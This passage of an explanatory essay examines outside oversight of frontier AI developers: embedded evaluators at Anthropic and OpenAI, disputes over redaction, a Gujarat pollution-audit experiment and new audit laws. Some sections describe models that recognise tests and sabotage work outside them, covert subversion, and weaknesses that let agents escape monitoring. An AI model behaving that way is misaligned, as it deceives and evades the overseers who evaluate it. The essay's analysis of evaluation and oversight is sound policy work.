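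Meta funded its board several years in advance through a separate body, whereas DeepMind's panel belonged to a division that its parent company could reorganise at any time. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier favour indirect funding like Meta's because a company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage.

There are too few cases to show which choice was decisive, and the boards that lasted may just have been less threatening to the institutions they reviewed. Stanford's institute doesn't depend on selling the results of the research it funds, and removing one video costs Meta almost nothing. By contrast, DeepMind's reviewers questioned a business model, and Axon's questioned a new product. Survival is also a poor measure of success, since the Zurich committee lasted but did not prevent the Reddit experiment. No regulator inspects the company boards as the FDA inspects medical ones,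 so outsiders have to judge them mostly from the boards' own reports and press coverage.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expect many companies to resist a board with enforceable powers because it would reduce their own. They also warn that a contract may be weaker than it appears, since a company that breaks one usually has to pay compensation but doesn't have to do what it promised. Company law can provide stronger rights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let it elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trust can replace directors who neglect safety, but this is a slow way to influence a release planned for the next month. OpenAI's board committee can halt a release directly.

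## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Axon's ethics board usually held two formal meetings a year, so its members saw little of the company's daily work. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's, and can see much more.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring embedded evaluators into his company. This was the first step in a plan that asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman also promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access", NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. No law required either promise. Both companies later signed a White House accord that includes independent evaluation but does not set out how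 evaluators should work.

### What outsiders miss when they test a finished model

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. This works less well as models learn to recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, calls this ability evaluation awareness. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well in tests it recognises and differently when customers use it.

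Suppose a model would sabotage one task in 100 during ordinary work, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. Evaluators who run 1,000 tests would see an average of 0.5 cases of sabotage, instead of the ten they would expect if the model couldn't recognise tests, and would have about a 61% chance of seeing no sabotage at all. With inside access, they could also examine what the developer rewarded the model for in training and what the model did on real work inside the company.

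In a January 2025 article listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous earlier. The attack on Hugging Face later supported this argument, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

An embedded evaluator can also study the company itself. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators can follow its decisions, speak directly to employees, check whether it is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Earlier reviewers saw less of the company. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and an internal team's draft critique of it, answered written questions and arranged interviews with key employees. Even with this much access, a reviewer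 has to know what to ask for, while someone who works in the building may come across a problem that nobody thought to mention.

Apollo Research gives another argument for letting outsiders examine how developers train their models. Developers will not publish their training methods, but Apollo suggests that an outsider could review them confidentially and report only whether the developer's safety claim holds. Apollo concedes that developers know far more than outsiders about their own training runs. But finding out whether a model has learned to scheme, or covertly work against its developers, takes different skills from building one. A specialist organisation could develop those skills and use them at several companies if they gave it access.

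### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, and Reuters reported these terms:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly | None named |
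| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share these details when there is a strong enough reason.

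Anthropic also keeps the six apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. This protects the company's secrets, but it also prevents most of the people best able to spot a mistake in the team's reasoning from checking its evidence.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to redact only information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks each redaction was justified. In the spring, by contrast, Anthropic could have suppressed METR's whole review.

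The value of the new terms depends on how narrow the predefined categories of redactable information are in practice. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November report on the speed of the company's research, and it removed most of the key evidence. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said this work was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it, so it was not a test of the new terms. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. If the categories include these, Anthropic could redact much of the same evidence again. METR could then object, but readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing what Anthropic had removed.

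Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners, who work for an agency that can order the bank to change. The rights Anthropic has announced for METR cover access and publication but include no power to stop a training run or a release.

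METR's team is also smaller than the teams that examine large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. METR's six will have to read as many documents as an employee would while also designing their own tests. Krell expects them to find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and miss others. METR could concentrate on a few important questions, as it did when it scrutinized Anthropic's staff survey, but readers could not then assume that the parts of the company it did not examine were free of problems.

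### Accenture and SecureBio

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Under the partnership, announced on 18 September, Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to find their weaknesses, study whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

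Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Four weeks later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, is large enough to survive the loss of Anthropic's fees, but its other business with Anthropic may matter more. Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments use AI, and it relies on Claude for its own programming. Faculty therefore has a conflict of interest, because finding a serious fault in Claude could embarrass its parent company.

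METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, has more freedom. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators new to the company while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a working relationship. This makes some sense because newcomers are more likely to misunderstand what they see, but Anthropic could correct misunderstandings by commenting on a draft. The right to approve reports also lets it block accurate ones.

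SecureBio, the nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, has the smaller task of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. It needs Anthropic's permission to publish, although the company said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. Secrecy is easiest to defend for biological weapons, but redactions would remove the dangerous details and still let SecureBio publish a conclusion that Anthropic disliked.

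### The dispute over editorial control

In September, Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters in October that both companies had been asking for strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic announced METR's terms a week later.

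Anthropic replied that this description was not accurate for all its discussions. It said its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and had decided what to publish. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

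These replies do not fully contradict the unnamed sources. Reuters saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company, the developer can remove the evidence for any finding it chooses, even without the right to approve the whole text.

The companies fear that evaluators will reveal their secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either measure would make the evaluation less useful. Employees may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and evaluators who can work at only one company at a time cannot build the shared expertise that Apollo described. On 14 October METR proposed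 that developers allow private interviews with staff.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator with access to several developers is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March that let them run public models at METR's expense, and that they tried but failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A developer can reduce this risk without controlling what evaluators write by keeping the data on its own computers, as OpenAI did in its summer pilot.

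Evaluators had set out minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's terms for METR largely meet the first two conditions, apart from the redactions and the excluded categories. Retaliation is harder to prevent by contract, because a developer that resents a report can decline to invite the evaluators back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access.

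### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a form of embedded evaluation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the computers OpenAI lent them stayed on the premises.

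The evaluators found several new weaknesses through which agents could have escaped monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a private 61-page report. The evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had done so.

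These terms differ from what OpenAI described to Reuters as its standard practice. They were also worse than those of the Hugging Face investigation, which people from the same two organisations carried out that summer. In that investigation, they could tell readers about important redactions. OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details private, since describing how to evade its monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving agent. But saying that it had removed something would not have helped either of them. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

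The pilot was still useful to OpenAI, which learned about faults in a system it relied on and said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards. The public gained much less, because the summary is too general for outsiders to judge how serious the faults were or whether OpenAI should have found them itself.

### Four assessors with narrower assignments

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

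Apollo has the most clearly defined assignment. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. They will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
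- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The last claim supports the two before it, because a clean test record is poor evidence if a model could plan sabotage without anyone noticing. The first claim requires evidence that an outsider could not get from a finished model, including training data, the rewards OpenAI gave and versions of the model saved partway through training.

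METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and has preliminarily agreed to test the monitoring system again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

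Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that a developer might buy has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

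OpenAI limits what Apollo can examine to agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Similar rules apply to publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects readers' ability to assess the conclusion.

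The rules about talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the records and report it if it found one. If the records were outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. This arrangement protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, and lets Apollo signal that something is missing. But the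 employees an embedded evaluator most needs to hear from are often those who are not on the list and want to report a gap like this in confidence. They can't do so, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI first.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not yet approved.

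OpenAI has admitted more organisations than Anthropic had by mid-October, and it is letting them study training itself, which outsiders have seldom been able to do. The public may learn more from this than from a broader programme with vague questions. But it is not the employee-like access Altman promised, because an employee can talk to most colleagues without permission and look into problems that nobody listed in advance.

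### The dismissed employees

OpenAI also fired three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been "just an awkward overpromise" and that OpenAI now wanted to abandon it quietly.

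NPR gave no reason for the dismissals, and the timing alone does not show that OpenAI was punishing anyone for helping outsiders. Korbak's criticism of the programme is easier to assess than his dismissal because it rests largely on terms that OpenAI and Apollo have published. The firings could still make evaluation harder, whatever their cause. An embedded evaluator relies on employees who are willing to point out problems, and those employees will have noticed that a colleague who worked closely with evaluators lost his job.

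### Dependence without payment

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no fees from developers and is funded by individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

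That is a large sum for a nonprofit of this kind, but Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year. If both figures indicate future funding, commercial firms that developers pay may soon do much more of this work than organisations that rely on donations.

Donations protect METR from one kind of pressure, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes another. For this pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the whole industry. The companies could redact or anonymise their own information but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor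 changes in response.

METR said it depended on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and METR's judgements during it. It let any company leave silently until that company had approved the use of its private information. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough, and said that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note to readers. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies.

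The right to leave silently could have distorted the results even if every sentence in the report was accurate. If six companies joined such a pilot and the two with the worst safeguards withdrew after reading their private reports, the public would read only about the other four and might assume they represented the whole industry. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but under its terms the public would not have known if it had.

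METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good practice as long as the evaluator also leaves out weak compliments. But an evaluator that wants to keep good relations with a company has a reason to remove only the criticism. The bias would resemble the one in Anthropic's staff survey, where the company checked only the answers that implied high risk. Such decisions can each be defensible and still, taken together, make the companies look safer.

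METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour about feeling pressure is a strong reason to trust it more than an evaluator that claims to feel none. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It could use its $71 million to hire more people for that, but the companies would still have to agree to take part.

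## Audits required by law, and the question of who pays the auditor

Embedded evaluators can work only where a developer lets them in. A law can require developers to accept an audit, but the laws and bills written so far generally let them choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested what happens when someone else does both.

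### The auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections were failing to enforce the limits. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water it released, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution board. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and renew their certificates every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

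Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to study this system. Regulators, auditors and factories all told them the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

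The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
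- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took second measurements at some of the plants that had kept the old system. The results were clearest for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who wanted a plant to pass without attracting attention would invent a reading just under the limit.

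Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%, but some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particle readings in the suspicious band, while the colleges found only 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the new rules had not simply attracted more honest firms. This is good evidence for the view in medical ethics that a conflict of interest is a fact about someone's situation, not their character.

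About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was lower by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. However, the share of readings within the limit barely changed, and the average depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to about 0.11.

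### How far the result applies to AI

The researchers introduced the new rules together, so they could not show which one mattered most. They argue that each rule depends on the others. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone occasionally repeats their measurements. If nobody repeats the measurements, a factory can bribe a randomly assigned auditor. Random assignment is also not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped by itself, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also raised the money for the fees themselves, so the experiment does not show how factories would react to paying into a fund.

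The main obstacle to copying the experiment in AI is getting a comparable second measurement. Anyone with the right instrument can get one from the same chimney ten days later, but two honest evaluators can get very different scores from the same AI model, like the imagined model that solved 54 hacking tasks for one team and 66 for another. If a regulator paid evaluators according to how closely they agreed with a second team, they would all have reason to use the same standard tests, and an evaluator who discovered a new danger would lose money.

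A second auditor can recheck some parts of an AI audit, such as whether a safeguard was switched on or whether a published score matches the test logs. METR did something similar when it found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey. But whether the remaining risk is "low" is a judgement, and a second auditor's judgement may be no more accurate than the first's.

There are also far fewer AI companies to audit. A Gujarati auditor who invented ten readings had about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that the colleges would check none of them. If an AI auditor writes one report a year for a single client, and a regulator rechecks 20% of reports, a dishonest auditor has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of going unchecked for three years. But with so few frontier developers, a regulator could recheck every report.

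### What Illinois requires

The government set the limits in Gujarat, but AI developers mostly write their own thresholds. The Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 doesn't change this. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year.

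The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with an equally dangerous model would be exempt until its revenue passed that threshold.

From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards and manages models it uses only internally. The duty to hire an auditor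 begins on the same day or 90 days after a company first meets the law's definition of a covered company, whichever is later.

The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, describes any important deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. But the law does not set the thresholds or limit how dangerous a model may be, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause if the law had applied in February 2026.

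Such an audit could still be useful. If a company's framework promised biological weapons filters on every platform, an auditor who found a gap like the one Anthropic missed for eleven months would have to report it.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant abuses, but the auditor still has a strong incentive to be lenient. If an auditor charges $4 million a year and hopes to keep the client for ten years, a harsh first report would not reduce that year's fee but could cost the auditor the other $36 million. The law does not limit how long an auditor can keep a client, and it does not require a state body to certify auditors. In both respects it is weaker than the old system in Gujarat, which still produced false reports.

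The law also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a developer could hire a firm like Faculty, whose parent company, Accenture, does a great deal of other business with Anthropic. The auditor must be competent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist for frontier AI safety.

The rules on access are better, because they entitle the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These are reasonable defences against theft, but an auditor without notes or copies will find it hard to defend a finding that the company disputes. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers to state or federal officials or to certain colleagues, but it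 does not extend this protection to reports made to the auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy. However, another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected them to obtain some.

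The auditor cannot stop a training run or a release. If a company skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest it is a far smaller share. The law sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report and creates no body to inspect auditors.

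### California, Europe and Washington

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, directs a state agency to set up a system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, these organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. The system is voluntary and begins in January 2027.

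AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. An early draft covered only audits required by some other state law, according to a 2025 California Assembly analysis, and California has not yet required frontier developers to be audited. Illinois will require companies to hire auditors but does not license those auditors. It could combine the two approaches by accepting only auditors on a register like California's.

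The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals more with tests of particular models than with yearly audits of a company. Signing is voluntary, but it is a straightforward way for developers to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks. They can skip this if a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories also agree to give evaluators enough access and time, and not to store or analyse the evaluators' test data without permission.

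The exception for a failed search is understandable while there are so few qualified evaluators. But a developer that sets demanding terms could fail to find an evaluator even if it didn't intend to.

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the bill would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. Requiring reports to a government body would go further than the Illinois law. That law allows a developer to comply with a federal law instead if the state judges the federal law at least equivalent, including its audit requirements.

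The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has similar provisions but no legal force. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI chose its own four assessors under its commitments to the accord.

| Measure | Status | Must developers use an outsider? | Who chooses the outsider? |
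|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Developer |
| California SB 813 | Law; takes effect in January 2027 | No | Developer |
| EU Code of Practice | In use since 2025; voluntary to sign | Yes, if they sign, with exceptions | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes, the largest | Developer, from licensed organisations |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; not enforceable | Only as a promise | Developer, in OpenAI's case |

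### Licensed verifiers and a shield from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private verification organisations to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. The idea is that private experts can keep up with AI better than legislators can. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would receive protection from certain lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models.

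Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and injured patients sue the developer for making the attack too easy. Certification would protect the developer from this claim, which it would otherwise have to fight in court. Developers would therefore have a reason to accept stricter oversight even if no law required it. Ball also wants certifiers to examine the whole company, including its research practices and internal models, because individual models change often. Such a certifier could have examined the kind of internal evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

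The legal protection makes the conflict of interest worse, however. A favourable report in Illinois is good for a company's reputation, but a certificate under Ball's plan could also save it billions of dollars in damages. The developer therefore has more to gain by finding a lenient certifier. If that certifier misses a danger, the patients lose their claim, and the developer has less reason to be careful.

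Ball expects certifiers to compete on price, methods and technical standards, and he proposes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". Government would also oversee the certifiers, but how much this helps depends on how well it does so. Medical review boards were under government oversight when officials registered a fictitious one.

Connecticut has chosen a milder version. According to AI Frontiers, the state passed a law in spring 2026 with a pilot scheme under which it may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates will help a company in court without fully protecting it. A judge could still hear evidence that the certifier had been careless. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have offered a shield from liability, but McNerney's office lists no such protection in the law that Newsom signed.

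### Audits at four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that a company's safeguards are adequate even if one read only the company's summary and the other examined its records and interviewed its staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

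Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that nobody can yet perform an audit at either of the top two levels, so an honest auditor today cannot promise to catch a company determined to deceive it. Publishing an audit's level would make this limit clear to readers. The Illinois law requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, but a legislator comparing two companies would find a common scale easier to use.

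Under the same proposal, audit findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A yearly report can be out of date within weeks if the company releases a new model or changes its safeguards, so auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after serious incidents.

Levels of assurance do not determine who pays the auditor, and any of the other designs could include them. Ball is one of the paper's many co-authors, not all of whom endorsed every claim in it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, to work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

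### Government examiners

A government could audit developers itself, as governments do when they send examiners into large banks. A developer could not dismiss these examiners, and they would not need its business. The developer could still pay for the audit, as national banks in the United States pay for their main federal supervisor through compulsory fees.

Even this does not always prevent firms from shopping for a lenient supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status so that a different federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, would supervise it. That agency had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide had to sell itself to a rival the following year, and Congress later abolished the agency. A single national examiner for AI would avoid this problem, though developers could still move some of their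 work abroad.

Ball argues that a central regulator would be a poor choice for practical and political reasons. Governments struggle to match the salaries and technical knowledge of AI companies, and their rules can take years to change. A government may also have a conflict of interest if it wants its country's companies to win an AI race or hopes to use their models in its army. The Tuskegee study showed that a public body can be a poor judge of its own projects.

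### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An auditor that wrongly calls a model safe may lose some of its reputation, but an insurer that does so has to pay for the damage. The insurer therefore has a reason to investigate carefully and charge reckless developers more. Developers could still choose their insurer, but a lenient insurer would be risking its own money.

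This works best for harms common enough for insurers to learn from, such as software agents that delete customers' files. It works less well for catastrophes. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing one, an insurer that ignores the danger has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of paying nothing for ten years. During that time it could charge less than its careful competitors and take their customers.

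Insurers also limit how much they will pay. If a policy covered $1 billion and a catastrophe did $50 billion of damage, the insurer would bear only 2% of the loss. It would therefore have too little reason to pay for expensive safeguards, even if it estimated the probability of the catastrophe perfectly. A higher compulsory limit would help, but only if insurers were willing to offer it. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have been asking governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and urge governments to settle the matter quickly.

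Insurance also conflicts with Ball's legal shield. An insurer pays when someone successfully claims against the developer, so it doesn't have to worry about claims the shield blocks.

### Hiring one's own referee

The essay argues against private verification. If developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them, those organisations have a financial reason to be lenient. Commercial medical boards have the same problem with the drug companies that hire them.

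Defenders can reply that most large companies already choose and pay their own financial auditors, and investors still rely on the results. But governments have had to add substantial oversight to make that system credible. In 2002, after major accounting scandals, the US Congress made the auditors of listed companies answer to a private nonprofit corporation, which decides who may perform audits, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the country's financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed such auditors' incentives.

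They also cite research on credit ratings, which are closer to AI risk assessments than pollution readings are, because a rating is a judgement that nobody can check with an instrument. The research compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it suggests that the problem in Gujarat also occurs where experts can reasonably disagree.

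Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and the developer has good reason to care which of them sees its secrets. An auditor assigned at random might also work for a competitor or have poor security. This risk justifies letting the developer object to a particular auditor for a stated reason, but not letting it choose the auditor. A regulator could keep a list of approved auditors, assign one from it and rule on any objections.

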